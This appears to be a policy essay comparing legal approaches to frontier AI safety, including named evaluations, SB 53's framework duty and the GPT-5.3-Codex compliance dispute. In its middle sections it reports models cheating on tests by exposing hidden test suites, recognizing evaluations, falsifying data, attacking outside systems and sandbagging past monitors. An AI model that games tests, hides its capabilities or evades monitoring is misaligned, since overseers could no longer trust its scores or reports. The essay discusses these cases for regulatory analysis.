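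Enforcement is also cheaper, because an inspector can compare records with a checklist without hiring experts to argue about probabilities. But the legal economist Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules cost more to write and open standards cost more to apply, so rules are worthwhile when the same situation recurs often. Incident reports and security checks recur across every developer and every release. A detailed test for one unusual risk might take an agency years to develop and apply to five models before it became obsolete.

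Prescribing a practice also holds rival companies to the same requirement, whereas under an open standard, two companies that run the same test could get different verdicts from different judges. But the same duty is a heavier burden for a smaller company. A $20 million trial costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 4 percent for one that earns $500 million, which is one reason the state laws exempt smaller developers from their heaviest duties.

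The strongest argument for a mandatory minimum is that it removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Two developers about to release similar models might each value a two-month safety trial at $100 million in avoided lawsuits and reputational damage. If both run the trial, each loses $50 million in delayed sales and comes out $50 million ahead. If only one does, it loses $400 million in sales to its rival. Each does better by skipping the trial whatever the other does, so without a law requiring it, neither runs the trial, although both would prefer that both did.

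A duty of care also applies to both companies, but each can persuade itself that a cheaper trial is reasonable, and a company that expects its rival to run one has a reason to do so first. Plans that developers write themselves are weaker still, because developers can change them. ARI claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments in the past two years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to back them up. Both organizations are campaigning for regulation, but the example above shows why competition might lead a company to break even a sincere promise.

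A floor binds only the companies the law covers. If the rival in the example were a Chinese company beyond the reach of US courts, the careful developer would still lose $400 million under an American law. Casar has acknowledged that this is why some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The objection is much stronger against a pause of unknown length than against a two-week test or a reporting deadline.

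### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's housing shows what can go wrong when a law specifies mainly the result. The Building Act 1991 replaced differing local rules, many of which named materials and methods, with a national code based on performance. Exterior walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and structural framing had to last at least 50 years. Designers could follow an official "acceptable solution", a detailed method that automatically counted as compliance, or propose another method and satisfy the local council or a private certifier that it would work.

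Over the following decade, builders put up many homes with smooth plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves or none, and enclosed balconies. Water entered through cracks and poorly sealed joints. Many walls had no drained gap behind the cladding, so the water stayed inside and rotted the timber frames. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

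In 2002, an official inquiry led by Don Hunn, a former head of New Zealand's public service, found that the whole building system had failed. Designers had left out details of how walls, windows and roofs joined, builders lacked skills the new materials required, and councils and certifiers had approved work without adequate evidence. Responsibility was so divided that nobody checked whether the parts together would keep water out. The inquiry did not recommend a return to the old kind of code.

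Supporters of prescription can reasonably point to the difficulty certifiers faced. On inspection day, a wall that would leak in three years looked much like a sound one, and the performance clause specified no feature for the certifier to check. By the time the rot appeared, builders had repeated the same mistakes thousands of times. An agency applying an outcome duty to frontier models would have a harder task, because it might see no failures before a catastrophic one.

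Others blame a 1995 revision of the national timber standard that allowed untreated kiln-dried pine in wall frames, which the agency that ran the code later accepted in an official solution. Treated frames would have survived some damp for longer. The error was in a prescribed method, and it spread because following that method guaranteed compliance. The political scientist Peter May argued in 2003 that the main weakness was accountability, because the system gave builders and certifiers new freedom without making them answer for the results. Vancouver also had widespread leaks in apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s, under a code that relied more on prescribed construction, which suggests that fashionable designs and wet weather were part of the problem.

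New Zealand responded by keeping its performance code but licensing builders, tightening the vetting of councils and requiring treated timber again in its official solutions. A revised solution for cladding scores each wall for risks such as wind exposure and narrow eaves, and specifies a drained cavity behind many kinds of cladding when the score is high. Designers can still propose another method. A frontier AI law could similarly accept a named trial as sufficient while letting a developer prove that its own trial is at least as good. The timber episode points to a risk in this approach, because developers who could rely on the official trial would have little reason to look for faults in it.

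### Box-ticking and the safeguards already agreed

Critics of prescription worry that companies will satisfy the rule and neglect the danger behind it. Volkswagen did this deliberately. In 2015 US regulators revealed that software in its diesel cars recognized the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A frontier developer could get a similar result without fraud by training its model to refuse the kinds of question in the official test. The model would then pass, but it might still answer similar requests that were worded differently.

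The objection is serious for named tests and pass marks but weaker against prescription in general, because companies also tick boxes under flexible duties. The Nimrod safety case became a paperwork exercise although no rule specified which hazards it had to identify. Box-ticking seems to depend more on whether someone competent checks the work than on how precisely the law describes it.

Defenders of prescription also reply that some safeguards are uncontroversial and easy to state. A 2023 survey by Schuett and other researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that 98 percent of its 51 respondents, from AI companies, universities and civil society, agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, admit outside auditors, restrict harmful uses and have specialists attack their models. The researchers chose whom to invite, so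 the figure overstates agreement in the wider field. The figure also covers only whether companies should do these things, not how. It therefore supports a legal duty to test for named risks, but not any particular test or score.

Legislators could sensibly prescribe that duty now, along with deadlines for reporting incidents, preservation of test records, protection of model weights and a rehearsed shutdown procedure. Most large developers would say they already do much of this, so the immediate gain in safety might be small. The rules would mainly stop them from dropping a safeguard when a rival released first, and would also require it of companies that had never adopted it. For other questions, such as how much help to a novice is too much, legislators would need a better test than they now have or another kind of duty.

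## Whether writing evaluations into law would freeze the science

The usual objection to a statute that names a test is that it would hold back the research needed to build a better one. The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluations of frontier models are immature, so any test that a legislature chose now would be a poor measure of danger.
2. Statutes change slowly, so the test would stay in force long after researchers had found its faults.
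3. Developers optimize for whatever test the law names.

On this view, naming a test in law locks in a poor measure and draws money and skilled people away from better ones. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act often make this argument. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI models, said when he welcomed the bill, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

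### Three time horizons for one model

There is strong evidence that evaluations are immature, and some of the best comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It bases the estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

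In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model put code into an intermediate submission that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored such attempts. The last two columns below add whether a law barring the release of any model with a time horizon above 20 or 100 hours would have blocked the model's release.

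| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (95% interval) | Limit of 20 hours | Limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Release barred | Release allowed |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Release barred | Release barred |

Cautious lawmakers might have required the whole interval to fall below the limit. Sol would then also have failed a 20-hour limit under METR's standard method, and a 100-hour limit with the cheating attempts excluded. Lawmakers would have had to decide how to treat cheating and uncertainty, probably before anyone knew that a model would cheat this much.

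METR's standard method would also have created a bad incentive under a legal ceiling. It counts cheating attempts as failures, which makes sense if the aim is to credit only honest work. But a model that cheated more would score lower and be easier to release, even though breaking into a hidden test suite takes skill.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An agency bound by a numerical limit could not have set aside a broken measurement and used other evidence, as METR did.

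### Two coding benchmarks and their audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with automated tests that check a model's fix. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem, and developers across the industry used it to report progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and reports that at least 59.4 percent of them were flawed. The most common flaw was that the tests checked for details missing from the problem description, so correct solutions failed.

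OpenAI chose problems that had defeated a model, so the share of flawed problems is lower in the whole set than in its sample. Even if every other problem was sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones made up 16 percent of the set. A model that failed all of them could score no higher than about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. Another fault raised scores. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which indicates that it had seen them in training.

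If a law set a maximum score on a capability test, a dangerous model could stay under the limit because the test rejected some of its correct answers, and a harmless model could exceed it by having memorized answers. SWE-bench Verified had both faults, so a regulator could not have corrected its scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026, it audited that benchmark too, after scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a human-supervised automated review judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark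 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to a model and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it under the Standard harness and 99.9 percent under the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed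 the model to work.

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent under the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than under the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's adapter score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent under the Standard harness without mentioning that the harnesses differed. A legislator who relied on the press would have greatly overestimated that summer's progress.

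If a law barred models that scored above 80 percent, Astra would be allowed when tested with the Standard harness and barred when tested with the adapter. The adapter score is probably the better guide to risk, because customers use the model with those features. But a developer that ran the test itself would have an incentive to use the Standard harness, and a statute that named only the benchmark would allow this.

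Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the two coding benchmarks test for dangerous abilities, but the same difficulty would arise in any test where a model works through many steps or uses tools, as in the earlier example of a model that became a competent laboratory coach when someone connected it to planning software. Trials with real novices avoid some of these faults because the novices ask questions in their own words and the results don't depend on an automated marker. But these trials cost more, and small ones give unreliable results.

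### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass and then misbehave in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use in a mixture of 746. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best.

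That experiment measures a prompted ability. It doesn't show that models look for tests unprompted or change their behavior when they find one, and the evidence on those points is mixed. Anthropic reported some concerning hints in its Opus 4.8 model but only modest effects on behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

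OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra would easily have met a legal requirement to stay below 1 percent. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

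Small changes in wording also matter. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked outside software projects. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Both results are useful to a regulator, since real users write both kinds of instructions. But under a statutory limit of 5 percent, Astra would have failed with the first instructions and passed with the second, so the law would have to specify the wording too.

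Capability tests have a related problem. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in ways that went undetected by the monitors designed to catch it. The system card contains no evidence that Astra did so unprompted. But a developer under a legal ceiling on capabilities would still benefit if its model underperformed, even if nobody intended it.

### How long a test stays useful

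Statutes change slowly. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, which is less than the two years a Congress lasts. A legislature that had written the benchmark into law in 2024 would have needed to amend the law in early 2026. If it had then followed OpenAI's advice and named SWE-Bench Pro, it would have needed another amendment within the year.

Moving the test from the statute into an agency's rules does not necessarily fix this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, cites the 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the "critical" incidents that companies must report still have no settled definition. Defining an incident is arguably easier than designing a test for a new kind of model. An agency can act faster than Congress, but only if it has the staff and isn't caught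 up in long disputes with the companies it regulates.

### Volkswagen and optimizing for the test

Volkswagen's emissions software is the standard example of a company optimizing for a legal test. It detected the official test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure.

Volkswagen knew the test procedure in advance, as a developer would if a statute set it out. Its cars behaved differently when they detected the test, and the findings on test recognition suggest that language models could do the same. Volkswagen also wanted a low reading, as a developer under a legal ceiling would.

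The Volkswagen comparison fits less well on blame. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, and US law already banned such devices. A language model can learn from its training data to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no one to punish and no section of code for an inspector to find. A ban on deliberate deception would therefore cover only part of the problem.

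The bigger difference is that outsiders could check the cars. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University who had driven diesel cars fitted with portable instruments reported far more nitrogen oxide on the road than in the laboratory. The pollutant was the same in both places, and everyone agreed on how to measure it. There is no equivalent check on how much a frontier AI model would help someone develop a pathogen, because nobody can wait for real attacks and count them.

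A rough equivalent of the road test exists for everyday misbehavior. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, so the replays still looked more like tests than real use did. Astra had a similar advantage over Sol in the cases where neither model voiced suspicion, though a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

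Europe's fuel consumption figures illustrate the freezing argument better than Volkswagen's fraud does. For decades the European Union relied on a gentle laboratory driving cycle that it last revised in 1997 and began to replace only in 2017. Carmakers exploited the tolerances in the procedure, mostly within the law. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 8 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in 2014. Regulators and carmakers knew about the gap well before the law changed.

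AI developers already optimize for tests without legal pressure, as the history of SWE-bench suggests. But a law that delayed the release of models with high capability scores would give developers a reason to prefer low ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly at the benchmark's puzzle games. Turning on two memory settings that OpenAI's own products use raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. If a high score had meant a delayed release, OpenAI would have had no commercial reason to look for those settings, and 13.3 percent might have remained the reported score. The premise that developers optimize for tests is therefore sound, and it is a reason to have someone else run them.

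### Whether one required test crowds out others

Even if all three premises hold, a legal test would draw effort away from better ones only if the law made other testing less worthwhile or used up the resources that such testing needs.

American crash testing suggests that neither has to happen. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car strikes a barrier. It tried the test on 11 midsize luxury cars, all of which had to meet the federal crash standards. Only three were rated good or acceptable, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to do better. The federal test remained in force without preventing the institute from developing a harder one. Insurers had a reason to fund that work because they had records of which crashes were still killing people. No comparable records exist for catastrophic harm from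 AI, so the incentive to go beyond a legal test would be weaker.

Limited testing time is a more immediate concern for AI. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. If a statute had required a particular test that took one of those days, Apollo would have had a third less time for its own methods. The effect would be worse if passing the test were also a complete defense in court.

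### Requiring tests without naming them

The most direct reply to the freezing argument is that a statute can require testing and leave the method to someone who can change it. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act present this as the main advantage of its licensed verifiers, and Fathom praises the bill for not fixing "a single testing method" in statute. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that criteria written for today's models will at best have the wrong numbers and at worst no longer apply. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, his colleague Samuel Hammond says that verifiers make the bill "adaptive in a way static rules never could".

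King nevertheless wants to use named tests for one purpose, deciding which models the law covers. Besides models above the bill's compute threshold, he would include any model that scored high enough on one of a set of benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. The law would then still cover dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power. Because the tests would not decide whether a model is safe, an error would do less harm. A harmless model with an inflated score would face extra oversight but not a ban.

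Critics of the bill want the government to have more control over testing. ARI's August blueprint (2026) would hold developers' safety frameworks to minimum federal standards. ARI also insists that models pass a substantive evaluation before release and that government have the final say on standards. In May, ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) called for standardized evaluations before deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit their models to an Energy Department testing program before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

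These proposals call for mandatory testing under government standards, but none asks Congress to write a particular benchmark into a statute. The strict version of the freezing argument therefore applies to a position that hardly anyone in this debate defends. The main disagreement is over who should choose the tests. A mistake in an official standard would affect every company, whereas competing verifiers could correct one another. But a developer that picks its own verifier might prefer a lenient one.

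Both options depend on institutions that are small or not yet established. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, has a budget of $15 million, which *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) considers too small for systematic model assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind developers only as far as the center's staff could keep up. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* predicts that the market for private verification will also take years to set up.

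### Access, data and money

Another reply is that legal requirements can create the demand and the data that a young science needs. Emissions law gave laboratories and instrument makers a reliable market, and the equipment for on-road tests already existed when regulators wanted them after the Volkswagen scandal.

A law could give evaluators the same access to every developer's models, and the right to publish, without specifying any tests. Evaluators faced limits on both in 2026. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of tests with that of GPT-5.5 instead. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

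A duty to keep full records of test runs and share them with an agency would do more for the science than a duty to report scores. A thousand scores from a flawed benchmark would mostly repeat its errors. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by examining the models' attempts and why they failed, and METR discovered Sol's cheating by looking at how the model had solved its tasks.

### When a weak test is better than none

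The remaining reply is that governments cannot wait for a perfect test while companies release more capable models. Whether a weak test helps depends on what it replaces. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and developers' own checks catch half of them, so five reach the public. A required test that catches 40 percent of those five reduces the number to three. But if developers respond by dropping their own checks, the required test catches only four of the ten, and six reach the public, one more than without the law.

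A law could keep the benefit by letting a high score trigger further investigation or stricter safeguards, but never letting a low score count as proof of safety or as a defense in court. This suits capability tests, because a genuine success shows that a model can do something, while a failure may reflect a poor harness or a faulty task. Someone would still have to check for memorized answers and cheating before treating a success as genuine.

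The rule works less well for tests of behavior, where a bad result can also mislead. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this explained the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its targets were not real, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. The institute also noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

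## The duty to publish a safety plan and follow it

The plan-based laws in California, New York and Illinois make each developer choose its own tests instead of specifying them in the statute. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution imposed similar duties decades earlier, so there is some evidence of how companies behave when the law lets them write their own rules.

### Management-based regulation

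Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a company's work that they govern. A technology rule governs what the company does, for example by requiring a particular filter on a chimney. A performance rule governs the output, for example by limiting the smoke. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the company to study its own hazards, decide how to control them and record its decisions. Legislators decide separately whether the company must carry out the plan and whether an official must approve it.

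The US meat and poultry rules issued in 1996 are an example of a duty to write a safety plan and follow it. Inspectors had traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the results may arrive after the meat has shipped. The new rules made each processor list the points in its production line where it could control contamination, set its own limit for each point, monitor those points, and correct the process when a reading went over the limit.

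According to Coglianese and Lazer, the case for such rules is strongest when the government cannot cheaply measure the result it cares about, which rules out a performance standard, and companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technology rule to suit them all.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition on measurement, since catastrophes are rare and the available tests are poor substitutes for observing them. It is less obvious that it meets the condition on variety, because frontier developers are few and use broadly similar methods, unlike food companies, which make anything from milk to frozen pizza. However, Coglianese and Lazer also count variation over time, and frontier models change faster than almost any other regulated product. The case for plan-based duties in AI therefore rests mainly on the speed of change.

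The small number of developers also weakens the common excuse that there are too many plans to check. The US rules on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities under one agency and 15,000 under another, far too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. Canada approves fish processors' plans before use, but the US regulator, which has less money for the job, does not. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's heaviest duties apply to only five to eight companies. A handful of officials could read every framework, but they would need the expertise to judge it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that this expertise is hard to find, because the conditions that make other kinds of rule fail also make a good plan hard to recognize.

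### Evidence from food and pollution

Compliance with the food rules was poor, but they apparently did some good. Three years after the rules began to apply to fish processors, most processors still had inadequate plans. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan but often lacked the training to judge the plan itself. The department nevertheless found 10 to 60 percent less *Salmonella* than before the rules, depending on the type of meat. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons do not rule out other causes.

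The same doubt applies to claims about pollution plans. Massachusetts credited its 1990s planning law with part of an 87 percent cut in toxic emissions, but several nearby states without comparable laws also did better than the national average. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, addressed this problem by comparing changes in toxic releases at plants covered by planning laws for toxic chemicals, which fourteen states had adopted, with changes at plants elsewhere. She used the reports that about 31,000 manufacturing plants made to a federal inventory.

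Plants under planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more than other plants did. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, then faded. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used plant-level data and found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programs can affect releases.

One likely reason the effect faded is that companies made the cheap improvements first. A plant that wastes less solvent buys less of it, so a law that makes managers look for waste can save the company money. The Massachusetts law did not require companies to follow their plans, yet about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. But a frontier developer would rarely save money by delaying a release to protect the public from a pandemic. Nor can anyone count the catastrophes a safety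 framework has prevented, as Bennear could count pounds of chemicals. The pollution studies are good evidence that planning helps companies find improvements they would welcome anyway, but weak evidence that it makes them accept costly ones.

### SB 53, clause by clause

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it "approaches" ten subjects. The entries in the right-hand column are invented to show how little a developer could promise under each heading.

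| Subject the framework must cover | An undemanding entry |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices | "We review new standards every year and adopt those that suit our products." |
| Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | A threshold far above anything current models can do |
| Applying mitigations based on those assessments | "Appropriate safeguards" for any model over the threshold |
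| Reviewing assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before release or extensive internal use | A meeting of senior executives |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Outside testing "where useful" |
| Updating the framework | One review a year, the legal minimum |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | "Industry-standard" access controls |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | A duty officer who decides what counts as an incident |
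| Governance to ensure that staff carry out the plan | A committee that reports to the chief executive |
| Managing risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight | Staff who read a sample of logs each month |

A court might not accept some of these entries as genuine descriptions, but if it did, the developer would have satisfied the duty to write a framework.

California also requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, so one that promises a test and skips it has broken the law. The Massachusetts pollution law had no equivalent requirement. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with the same exception as New York's for reasonable statements made in good faith.

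A large developer must also publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

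The section includes no test of whether the framework is good enough. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, specify any evaluation or give any official the power to reject a framework. The word "adequacy" appears once, in the clause on mitigations, under which the developer reviews whether its own mitigations are adequate.

A developer can also weaken its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to convince anyone that the justification is sound. On a plain reading, it could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the change a few weeks later.

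### Whether SB 53 creates a duty of care

Section 22757.12 of SB 53 requires only that a developer write a plan covering the right subjects, follow it and describe it honestly. It does not require the developer's precautions to be reasonable, and uses the word "reasonable" only about the reporting schedule and about honest mistakes in public statements. Brookings claims that the law's catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", but the definition of catastrophic risk determines only which harms the plan must address, not how much of that risk a developer may accept.

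A developer's framework need only describe its approach to national and international standards and to independent assessments. Brookings also overstates this requirement, saying that frameworks must "show alignment with national and international standards" and include independent assessments. In the pathogen example, a developer with an unreasonably high danger threshold could release a model that coaches novices without breaching this section, as long as it had followed and honestly described its plan. That developer would probably have breached the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor.

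A developer's own wording can still create something like a duty of care. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release models with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If SB 53 makes that promise binding, a court might have to decide how much protection is sufficient, which is close to deciding what is reasonable. OpenAI could reply that it promised only to follow a process in which its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and its leaders decide. A developer could avoid this argument by leaving the phrase out.

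### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a developer had followed its framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity, meaning the company could not rule out that the model might, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

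The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards whenever a model with High cyber capability was in large-scale use inside the company. These safeguards protect against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that the framework did not require the safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggered them. It said the "intended meaning" was that they applied only when this capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability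 in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

Whether OpenAI had complied probably depended on the interpretation. According to the system card, the company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI explains why its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI seems to have been in breach if High cyber capability alone triggered the duty, but if long-range autonomy was also necessary, it was in breach only if the model had that autonomy.

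The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluation or threshold for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same system card reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the problems in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios.

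OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it concluded that the safeguards weren't required because it lacked evidence of long-range autonomy. SB 53 does not require a developer to treat uncertainty the same way throughout its framework.

Critics rejected OpenAI's account of the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives each side some support. Like the Midas Project, it listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber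 capability, but it added "probably".

Ten months later, no court or regulator has publicly settled the question. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its later public actions concerned the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

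On November 16 he sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Associated Press article mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. He does not appear to have announced any action on the February complaint.

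A prosecutor has practical reasons to prefer those older laws. A nuisance claim does not depend on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in a company document, and an order to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. The plan was still of some use to him, because part of his case is that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive.

### How ambiguity helps the author

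OpenAI may well have intended the interpretation it gave, but nobody outside the company can tell. A company that writes an unclear rule can choose its interpretation after learning which one it can meet, and it also holds most of the evidence needed to check whether it complied under that interpretation. The Midas Project could read the framework, but it could not run its own autonomy tests on OpenAI's internal systems or question the experts who judged the model.

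Contract law partly remedies ambiguity, because courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Section 22757.12 contains no such rule. Because SB 53 imposes penalties, a court might even interpret an ambiguous plan in the developer's favor. Ambiguity also helps the developer under the ban on misleading statements, since it makes it easier to show that a false claim of compliance was made in good faith.

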